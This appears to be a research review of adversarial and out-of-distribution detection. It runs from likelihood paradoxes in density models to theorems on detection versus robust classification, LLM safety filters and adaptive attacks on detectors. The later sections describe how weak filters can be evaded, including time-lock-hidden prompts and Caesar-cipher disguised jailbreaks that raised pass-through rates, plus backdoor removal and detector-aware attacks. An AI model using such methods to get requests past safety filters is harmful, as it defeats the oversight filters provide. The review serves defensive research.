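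A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on SVHN house numbers, where lower means more likely. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density around 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical photograph. A detector that rejects low-density images would let the house numbers through.

PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, which are built on quite different principles, gave the same result. Glow also gave it with other datasets. After training on pictures of clothing, it gave higher density to handwritten digits, and after training on celebrities' faces, it gave higher density to house numbers. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher density to CIFAR-10.

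Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in Glow's formula,

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The second term measures how much the model stretches space around the image, and it accounted for the house numbers' higher density. However, the house numbers still had a higher density under a version of the model that stretches space equally everywhere. The proposed explanation is that house numbers vary less than photographs around a similar average image, so they will have a higher density if the log density curves downwards around that average.

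Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance explanation by adding faint random noise to the house-number images. This raised their pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Under the variance explanation, their density should barely have changed, but it fell below that of the photographs.

Lu and colleagues propose that deep networks give higher density to simpler images regardless of the training data. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models and compared each ranking with one by JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation) was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts pixels one after another.

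They then retrained three of the models on only the lowest-density image in the training set. The new rankings correlated with the original ranking at 0.94 or more for iGPT and 0.84 or more for Glow, but at only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. A model trained on one cluttered picture can hardly have learned the distribution of photographs, so the network and how it is trained must account for much of the ranking.

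This also helps explain why attacks and harmless noise both lowered an image's density in Song and colleagues' tests. Both add fine detail, which makes an image less simple. If this is right, their detector would be of little use against an attack that leaves the image as smooth as before.

### The typical set

A density model may be right to give plain images high density, because in a high-dimensional space the region of highest density can contain almost none of the samples.

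A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of the squares of its 3,072 coordinates, and each square averages 1, so the distance is usually close to √3,072, or about 55.4. More than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 from the origin. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a distance of 55.4, but the chance that a sample falls within half that distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

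Samples from this Gaussian almost never fall near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the distance from the origin, starting at 55.4, raises the density by a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰ but shrinks the volume of the ball by a factor of about 10⁹²⁵. Nearly all samples fall in a thin shell called the typical set. A detector that rejects only low densities would therefore accept the origin as the most ordinary point.

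Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house numbers are in a similar position to the origin. The models never generate anything that looks like a house number, despite the high density. They therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose density is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M inputs, the test flags the batch if

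| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

where H is the average of −log p over the training set, and ε is set using ordinary images held back from training. They used Glow and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Batches of 2 flagged | Batches of 10 flagged | Batches of 25 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
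| ImageNet (varied photographs) | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test can detect the house numbers from the original puzzle when they arrive ten at a time. Needing a batch is a serious limitation against attackers, who need only one input to get through and can mix it with ordinary ones. The test also sometimes failed on batches. When Glow was trained on celebrities' faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution of densities as the faces, so no threshold on density could separate them.

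The Gaussian example also shows that an atypical point can pass a test for typical density. The point with 55.4 as its first coordinate and 0 everywhere else lies at the typical distance from the mean, so it passes. Yet its first coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the mean, and the Gaussian would practically never produce a value that large.

Real images don't fit the thin-shell picture very well either. Guth and colleagues found that the densities of 50,000 photographs spanned a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, whereas as many samples from a Gaussian of the same dimension would span a factor of less than 10²⁰⁰. If ordinary images vary this much in density, a test has to accept a very wide range of values to avoid false alarms, which probably explains why it needs batches.

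### Ensembles, ratios and corrections

Other fixes keep the generative model but change how the detector uses it. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several and notes that they still base the decision on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood.

One fix is to train several models and penalise inputs on which their likelihoods disagree, using a criterion called WAIC. Choi, Jang and Alemi reported good results with it, but in 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce them. Guth and colleagues found that models trained on enough data agree closely, so the models may share a bias that this method would miss.

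Likelihood ratios are better motivated. Ren and colleagues trained a second model on corrupted versions of the training data, to capture general background features, and divided the first model's likelihood by the second's. If both models give high density to plain images, much of that effect cancels in the ratio. Serrà and colleagues proposed a related correction that compares the likelihood with how well an ordinary compression program compresses the image.

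Lu and colleagues tried a correction of this second kind on Glow, using JPEG size. The corrected ranking still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. They argue that such corrections can improve detection on particular pairs of datasets while leaving the bias largely in place. A correction that separates photographs from house numbers may therefore not separate photographs from other unfamiliar inputs.

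Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each input before computing its likelihood, with stronger perturbations for inputs less similar to a stored bank of ordinary examples. As intended, ordinary inputs then received higher likelihoods than out-of-distribution ones, but this happened even when the flow model was given only meaningless noise instead of the image. The detection must therefore come from the comparison with stored examples, so the result is little evidence that the density itself is useful.

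### Changing the coordinates

All these repairs assume that a better estimate or a better use of the density would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not, because density depends on the coordinates in which one describes the data. If an invertible function f changes x into new coordinates, the new density is

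p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Where f stretches space, the density falls, and where f squeezes space, it rises. No information is lost or gained.

Even in one dimension, changing how inputs are recorded can change which ones have the lowest density. Suppose x is a waiting time in minutes with the exponential density e^(−x). Long waits have the lowest density, so a detector that rejects the 5% of waits with the lowest density rejects those above about 3 minutes. If we instead record each wait as u = 1 − e^(−x), the share of waits that are shorter, the values are uniform between 0 and 1. Every wait then has the same density, and the detector cannot use density to rank them. If we record the square root of u, the original order reverses and the shortest waits have the lowest density.

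| Coordinate | Density | Waits in the lowest-density 5% |
|---|---|---|
| x | e^(−x) | longer than 3.0 minutes |
| u = 1 − e^(−x) | 1 everywhere | undefined, because all waits tie |
| v = √u | 2v | shorter than 0.05 minutes (3 seconds) |

The three detectors have the same waits and exact densities, but the first rejects the longest waits and the third rejects the shortest.

Le Lan and Dinh extend this to any number of dimensions. Applying the same method to one coordinate after another turns any continuous distribution that is positive on a convex region into a uniform one, where typicality tests also fail. Stretching a single coordinate can give every point almost any density. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. Training a network until its features follow a standard Gaussian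 therefore doesn't determine which inputs count as unusual.

The argument depends on a principle they state explicitly, that with unlimited data, a method for finding anomalies should give the same answer in any coordinates. They defend it by analogy with classification, where a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if its pixels are encrypted. The analogy is imperfect because a classifier learns from labels, which fix the right answer in any coordinates. An anomaly detector has no labels, so its coordinates may be its only information about which differences matter. One can reasonably reject the principle and say that the defender supplies this information by choosing good features.

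Under this reply, the density alone still does not determine what is anomalous, which was the main point, and detection depends on the choice of features. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to confuse a detector, but they note that pixel values already result from choices about camera sensors, processing and resizing that were made without anomalies in mind.

Le Lan and Dinh also assume that the density is positive everywhere. If anomalies lie where ordinary data have exactly zero density, the problem disappears, because zero divided by any stretching factor is still zero. Other researchers take this view and blame the house-number result on badly estimated models. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data gives every image a positive density. Their answer is fairly convincing for adversarial inputs, since camera noise could in principle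 produce the tiny perturbations that some attacks use.

The mathematics applies to continuous inputs. An 8-bit image or a piece of text is one of a finite number of possibilities, and relabelling them does not change their probabilities. But low probability is still a poor sign of an anomaly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which nobody will ever see. Le Lan and Dinh add that the probabilities depend on how we divide the inputs, such as how a language model splits text into tokens.

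A detector can escape the argument only by assuming something about where anomalies lie. In the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) from the previous section, that assumption is q(x), the density of the attacks. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A detector that uses p(x) alone treats q(x) as constant, but a density that is constant in one coordinate system may not be constant in another. In the waiting-time example, the first detector assumes that anomalous waits are spread evenly over minutes, and the third assumes that they are spread evenly over v.

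Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that if anomalies are spread evenly over the space in which one measures density, no detector can have a higher AUROC than a threshold on the density. That assumption may be tolerable for accidents and sensor faults, but attackers have no reason to spread their inputs evenly, and they can choose them after the defender has settled on q(x).

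### Recent generative models

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step, generate much better pictures than the models of 2018. They learn the gradient of the log density, which in the worst case is no easier than estimating the density itself. *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (2024) gives an error rate of n^(−2/(d+4)) for n samples in d dimensions. With constants set to 1, an error of 0.1 in 10 dimensions takes 10 million samples.

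Newer generative models still give higher densities to simple images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images that diffusion models give the highest density and found cartoons and blurry pictures. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), the most likely of 12,000 generated images were simple, with clean backgrounds. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in rectified flows, a newer relative of diffusion models.

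Some detectors add noise to an input and measure how well a diffusion model restores it, instead of using a density. This can fail in a similar way, because the model may restore an unfamiliar image as well as a familiar one or better. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) added a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are to the input. The combination raised the average AUROC by about 0.06 over the strongest alternatives.

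Densities have worked better in narrower settings. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) used a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of a scientific model's input and its prediction. Once the diffusion model had trained for long enough, this likelihood clearly tracked the size of the prediction error.

Järve and colleagues asked whether density-based detection fails because the densities are estimated on pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier instead and used its density to detect images from other datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, images of house numbers were no longer hard to detect. The AUROC was 0.933, about the same as the 0.927 for a simple method based on distance to the nearest training examples.

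The density did badly on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of photographs. The table gives AUROCs for datasets that resemble the training data ("near") and datasets that do not ("far").

| Score on ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model's density | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
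| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, which would make this a failure of estimation. The anomalies may also be far from evenly spread in these features. Either way, the simple distance score did better in every column, so these results do not yet justify using a more powerful density model. The anomalies in these tests were also ordinary pictures from other collections rather than attacks.

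## What has been proved about whether detection is easier than robust classification

A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an altered picture of a panda, while a robust classifier has to label it "panda". For attacks within a perturbation budget, Tramèr proved that detection's advantage is at most a factor of two in the size of the budget, if computing time is unlimited. The theory for language models is newer and harder to apply to the systems people use.

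### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let f be a classifier and g a detector that outputs either a label or ⊥, which means that it rejects the input. For an ordinary input x with true label y, x̂ is an altered version and d(x, x̂) is the distance between them. In symbols, the two kinds of robust risk that Tramèr defines, described earlier in words, are

R(f, ε) = E[ max 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

R_det(g, ε) = E[ max 1{g(x) ≠ y or g(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

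Both maxima are taken over every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over ordinary inputs. As before, the detector may reject altered inputs but not original ones.

The theorem starts from any detector g with robust risk β at budget ε. It constructs a classifier f that never rejects, has a robust risk of at most β at budget ε/2 and is at least as accurate as g on unaltered inputs. Given an input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

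1. If g accepts x̂, output g's label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search for any point x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that g accepts, and output the label g gives to x′.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

To see why this works, take an ordinary input x that g handles correctly at budget ε, and suppose the attacker moves it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If g accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search will find something, since g accepts x itself and x is within ε/2 of x̂. Whichever point x′ it finds, the triangle inequality gives

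d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and because g accepts it, its label must be right.

As an example of the construction, suppose class A is at 0 and class B is at 10 on a line. The detector labels points within 1 of 0 as A, labels points within 1 of 10 as B and rejects everything else. An attacker who can move an A by up to 8 cannot reach the points labelled B, which begin at 9. The detector is therefore robust at 8, and the theorem gives a classifier robust at 4.

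| Input | Detector's output | Accepted points within 4 | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | no search needed | A |
| 4 | rejects | 0 to 1, all labelled A | A |
| 5 | rejects | 1, labelled A, and 9, labelled B | either |
| 6 | rejects | 9 to 10, all labelled B | B |

An A or a B moved by 4 still gets the right label. No classifier could be robust to moves of 5 for both classes, because an A and a B can both move to the point 5, which can have only one label. A detector can reject that point, so an attacker has to cover nearly the whole distance between the classes to fool it.

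Tramèr compares detection and robust classification to detecting and correcting errors in a code. If a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The construction also works in reverse, turning a classifier f that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ if f gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it, and otherwise outputs f's label. Suppose the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x and labels it wrongly. Then f must give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so f was not robust on x.

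The proof requires a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point exists under the usual distances between images, at least if pixel values can vary continuously, but it may not exist when distance is the number of changed words. For example, if two texts differ in three words, no third text is within one and a half changes of both.

Turning a classifier into a detector lowers clean accuracy. The new detector rejects any ordinary input that lies too close to the classifier's decision boundary, even if the classifier labels it correctly, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy would give a detector that rejects or mislabels 40% of ordinary inputs. Turning a detector into a classifier does not lower clean accuracy.

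Together, the two theorems show that any limit on robust classification that holds regardless of computing power also applies to detectors at twice the budget. Tramèr cites as an example earlier proofs that robust classification sometimes needs more training data than ordinary classification. Proofs that robust classification takes too much computing time do not transfer, because the constructed classifier is itself very slow. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255 per pixel value, it has up to 9³⁰⁷² images to search, or about 10²⁹³¹. A heuristic search might often succeed, since it needs only one accepted point within ε/2, but it is not guaranteed to.

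### A check on published detectors

The theorem helps in judging claims about detectors. Tramèr considers two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10, one for a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and one for a detector that achieves 90% at 8/255. The best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would immediately doubt the first claim. But the second claim implies the first if computing time is ignored.

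Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + missed attacks + clean error)

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 5% clean error, at most 20% false positives and at most 19% missed attacks, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 56% at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

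The table shows this detector, three described earlier, and two others, one by Miller and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues. The first row is for MNIST and the rest are for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by the paper | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis distance) | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
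| Feinman and colleagues (kernel density) | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. This is probably because most of the papers tested only a few fixed attacks, and attacks aimed at the detectors later broke many of them. Tramèr treated the results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, so his check doesn't settle whether the detectors caught the attacks in their own tests. It does make it very hard to believe that they would catch every attack within the allowed perturbation size.

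Raghuram and colleagues' claim about MNIST could not have been right, because they allowed changes of up to 8.9 in L2 distance, which is more than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can often replace a 3 with a real 8.

A detector that passes the check may still be easy to break, since passing shows only that its claims do not exceed what classifiers have already achieved. The check also assumes that unlimited computing time during classification would not by itself add much robustness. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether this is true. His main evidence is that adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data rather than computation. Results for systems with proven robustness fit the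 factor of two closely, with 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

### Attacks without a distance limit

Tramèr's proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some attacks have no such distance. In one common attack, an attacker puts a printed sticker, or patch, somewhere in the scene. Two small stickers in opposite corners are each a small change, but no single small sticker covers both, so sticker size does not behave like a distance. Jailbreaks are even further from the theorem's setting because the attacker can write an entirely new prompt.

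In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) removed the distance limit. Their attacker can submit any inputs, knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power, but their classifier may abstain. They proved that it makes few errors on the attacker's inputs and rarely abstains on ordinary ones, provided that the correct rule belongs to a class with bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules that label every number above a threshold positive, and 2 for rules that label every number in an interval positive.

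In the MIT course notes *Lecture 18*, Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain the basic idea, which is to abstain on a new input when two rules that both fit the training data disagree about it. Suppose the training examples are in class A at 0, 1 and 2 and in class B at 8, 9 and 10, and the correct rule is a threshold. Every threshold between 2 and 8 fits, so the classifier abstains in that range and answers everywhere else. Its answers are right because all the thresholds that fit, including the correct one, agree on them.

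For intervals, this simple version can abstain on everything. If all the training examples lie outside the correct interval, a tiny interval around any new point fits the data, and so does the rule that labels everything "outside". The two rules disagree about the new point, so the algorithm abstains. The 2020 algorithm avoids this by examining a batch of unlabelled test inputs together, which lets it ignore disagreements that affect only a few of them. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that these unlabelled examples are provably necessary.

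The guarantee covers every possible attack, but it is not much help with large neural networks. These can fit almost any labelling of their training data, so networks that agree on the training data could disagree nearly everywhere else. A classifier that followed the rule would have to abstain on almost every input.

### When many answers are correct

A classifier's input has one correct label, but a language model can give many good answers to the same prompt. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, first posted in April 2025, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that this difference can matter. In their model, the defender trains and publishes a model f, and the attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs. A defender who relies on detection can only flag the batch or let f's answers stand, while one who relies on mitigation can also replace f's answers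 with better ones. Both defences must rarely flag ordinary batches and must leave few wrong answers in any batch they don't flag.

For classification, a detector exists whenever a mitigator does, and vice versa. A detector counts as a mitigator because the definition of mitigation allows flagging. To make a detector from a mitigator, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with those of the classifier f and flags the batch if too many differ. Suppose that on ordinary batches each is wrong on at most 2% of inputs. They then differ on at most 4%, so the defender can flag any batch where they differ on more. If an attack makes f wrong on more than 7% of inputs while the mitigator is wrong on at most 3%, they differ on more than 4% and the batch is flagged.

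Gluch and Goldwasser point out that this conversion is efficient and needs no distance limit, unlike Tramèr's. The result is weaker in one respect, because their mitigator may reject every attack, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always output a label.

Comparing the outputs of f and the mitigator stops working as a way to detect attacks when an input has many correct answers. Two good translations of a sentence usually differ, so a difference between f and the mitigator is no evidence that f is wrong. Some other detection method might still work, so Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which, under several cryptographic assumptions, mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible.

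Each question in the task has a level k and carries a cryptographic proof that someone has seen k different digital signatures. Nobody can forge these signatures, and they come only from training examples. A correct answer is itself a question, at level k + √k or higher (with √k rounded down). A model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to about level K.

Suppose K is 10,000. The attacker asks f a level-1 question, then sends each answer back as the next question. After at most about 200 rounds, the attacker has a question that f cannot answer, and has used almost no data.

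The detector can't recognise this hard question because the attacker encrypts it, and half of all ordinary questions are encrypted too. The encryption scheme lets a model compute an answer without decrypting the question. Questions this hard are extremely rare in ordinary data, so a detector that knew the exact density would flag the attack. But no efficient detector can tell how hard an encrypted question is without breaking the encryption. This adds a computational obstacle to the problems with density described in the previous section.

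After the question arrives, a defender who uses mitigation collects a number of fresh examples proportional to √K, roughly a hundred here. With these examples, the defender can answer questions slightly harder than any the attacker could have extracted from f. The defender then answers the encrypted question without knowing whether it was an attack.

A later version of the paper keeps the separation for generative tasks and again finds none for classification. It adds a second task in which computing time, rather than data, is scarce. In this task, the defender continues a long calculation from where the attacker's question stops.

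Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, study a related case in which the defender removes a backdoor without detecting it. A backdoor is a flaw that a malicious trainer plants to make the model fail on inputs that carry a secret mark. The method applies to certain functions whose value at one input can be computed from their values at others. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function h, so h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r). The defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Neither input is likely to trigger the backdoor, even if x carries the mark.

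Language has no comparable algebra, and the task with encrypted questions is unlike anything people ask chatbots. The result proves that the equivalence for classification does not extend to all generative tasks, but it gives no reason to expect a particular jailbreak to be undetectable. The attacker also gets only one attempt. An attacker who could send the improved answers back as new questions would presumably reach higher levels, and the defender would have to keep collecting data.

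### Filters with less computing power than the model

Operators often use a small model to screen prompts for a much larger one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that this can fail completely. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

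The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a fixed number of steps to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The standard example is to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes.

With n = 77 and t = 10, a solver who starts from 2 and squares repeatedly modulo 77 gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that no known method can find them from n in a reasonable time.

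The attacker hides a request by encrypting it with the solution to a puzzle. Writing an ordinary prompt involves many arbitrary choices, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello", and the attacker uses these choices to encode the puzzle and the encrypted request. The prompt still reads normally. The specially built model recovers the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish these choices from random ones.

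There are two large gaps between this theorem and deployed filters. The first is that the theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than t^a steps, where t is the number of steps the model takes per token and a is some exponent below 1. If a were 1/2 and t were 10¹², a filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps.

Ball and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because filters are usually smaller than the models they guard, and they mention Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters. But the theorem doesn't cover a filter that takes a tenth of the model's running time t when t is large, because t/10 eventually exceeds t^a for any a below 1. So their conclusion that safety needs at least as many resources as capability goes beyond what they prove.

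The second gap is that the theorem concerns a model built to solve hidden puzzles. Gluch, who also worked on the theorem, and colleagues say it does not show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable to jailbreaks. They also say it does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model.

An earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), defends such artificial constructions by noting that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Its example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that many had considered an edge case until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The paper also proves that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, every polynomial-time filter fails, even one slower than the model. This is a serious concern if the developer may be malicious,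 but much less so if the developer is honest and the attackers are outsiders.

Ball and colleagues prove that a filter on a model's output can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. Their theorem applies only when harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. It does not apply if the filter can easily recognise the harm, as it might with bomb-making instructions.

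Some filters rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. If a hidden watermark can survive the rewriting, a hidden request can too.

Ball and colleagues tested a much simpler form of hiding on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the original prompts and ShieldGemma let through 79%. Disguising the prompts with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, raised these figures to 88% and 92%. For a jailbreak to succeed, the main model also has to decode the prompt and comply. They give two examples in which this approach worked better than the plain prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model.

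These experiments support the idea that a strong model can understand a disguise that a weak filter misses. They do not test the theorem's main claim, that the disguised prompts look ordinary, because text in a Caesar cipher looks strange. A computer can also decode it almost instantly by trying all 25 shifts.

### Does every set of guardrails have a failing prompt?

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues more broadly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will get through. Guardrails here include trained filters, fixed rules and the model's own safety training, so the claim would apply equally to detection, adversarial training and patching.

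The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. For each forbidden prompt x, Vassilev considers the statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

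Suppose a reliable checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program must contain the number n, but even a million takes only 20 bits to write. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can output. This contradiction means the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt.

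The argument about program length is standard, but the conclusion about guardrails does not follow from it. A filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that blocks everything stops every adversarial prompt, even though it can't verify Vassilev's statement. Such a filter is useless, but the proof doesn't require a filter to be useful.

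Vassilev extends the theorem to models that accept prompts only up to some maximum length. There are finitely many such prompts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would work in principle. Vassilev says that testing every possible prompt would take more resources than exist on Earth, which is true but shows only that exhaustive testing is impractical.

The conclusion may still be right for every useful filter. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A filter that sees only this sentence cannot always treat all three correctly. Ball and colleagues also describe work by Glukhov and colleagues (2024), who construct cases in which no algorithm can decide whether an output is harmful. This is closer to the result Vassilev needs because the undecidable property is harmfulness itself.

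Even with a valid proof that a failing prompt exists, an attacker would still have to find it. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and one prompt in a million works. An attacker who tries prompts at random will spend $10,000 on average before succeeding. If updates reduce the share to one in 100 million, the average rises to $1 million. Failing prompts exist in both cases, but far fewer attackers can afford the second. Real attackers search more cleverly, so the cost depends on their search methods as well as on how rare the failures are.

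Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not show attackers how to construct an attack. According to NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof, he advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them and prepare to recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

This advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the theorem. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem would still apply. The case for updating depends on how much harder, if at all, each repair makes it to find the next attack.

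## Detectors tested against attackers who know about them

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors for image classifiers, using full knowledge of how each one worked. The detectors came from the first seven papers on the subject. All ten failed, and on CIFAR-10 the attacked images that got past them looked no different from the originals. Researchers have since attacked newer detectors in the same way, usually with the same result.

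### Adding the detector to the attack

An attacker who knows about the detector can add a penalty for being flagged to Carlini and Wagner's original objective and minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′))

As before, ℓ(x′) is small when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The new term ℓ_D(x′) is zero when the detector accepts the image and grows as the score moves further past the threshold. Most detectors are differentiable, like the classifier, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score and lower both terms in one search.

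This usually works because an image has so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, and for small steps, keeping the detector's score constant rules out only one of them. Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is 60° from the direction that raises the detector's score fastest. The attacker can instead step at right angles to the detector's direction, which keeps the score about the same and makes sin 60°, or 87%, as much progress against the classifier. At 10°, each step makes only 17% as much progress, so the attack takes longer and probably needs a larger change to the image, but it can still continue.

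The attacker needs an image within the budget that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. A detector could in principle leave no such image, but by Tramèr's theorem it could then be used to build a classifier robust at half the budget, if computing time is ignored.

### Results for the ten detectors

The table summarises what Carlini and Wagner found. Distortion is the average L2 distance between the original image and the attacked one. For the undefended networks it was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Principal components are directions in the data, ordered by how much ordinary images vary along them, from most to least.

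| What the defence uses | Oblivious attack | Attack aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "attack" class in the classifier | MNIST: 98.5% caught | MNIST: none caught, distortion 2.26 |
| A separate network trained on attacks | MNIST: 98% caught | MNIST: none caught, distortion 2.31 |
| A network that reads the classifier's hidden layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: evaded, distortion 0.227 |
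| The last principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | MNIST: evaded |
| A classifier that sees only the first principal components | Not tested | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the hidden layers | MNIST: 62% caught, 37% false positives at the first layer | Had already failed |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | No difference found, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Had already failed |
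| Kernel density | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | MNIST: evaded, distortion 3.81 |
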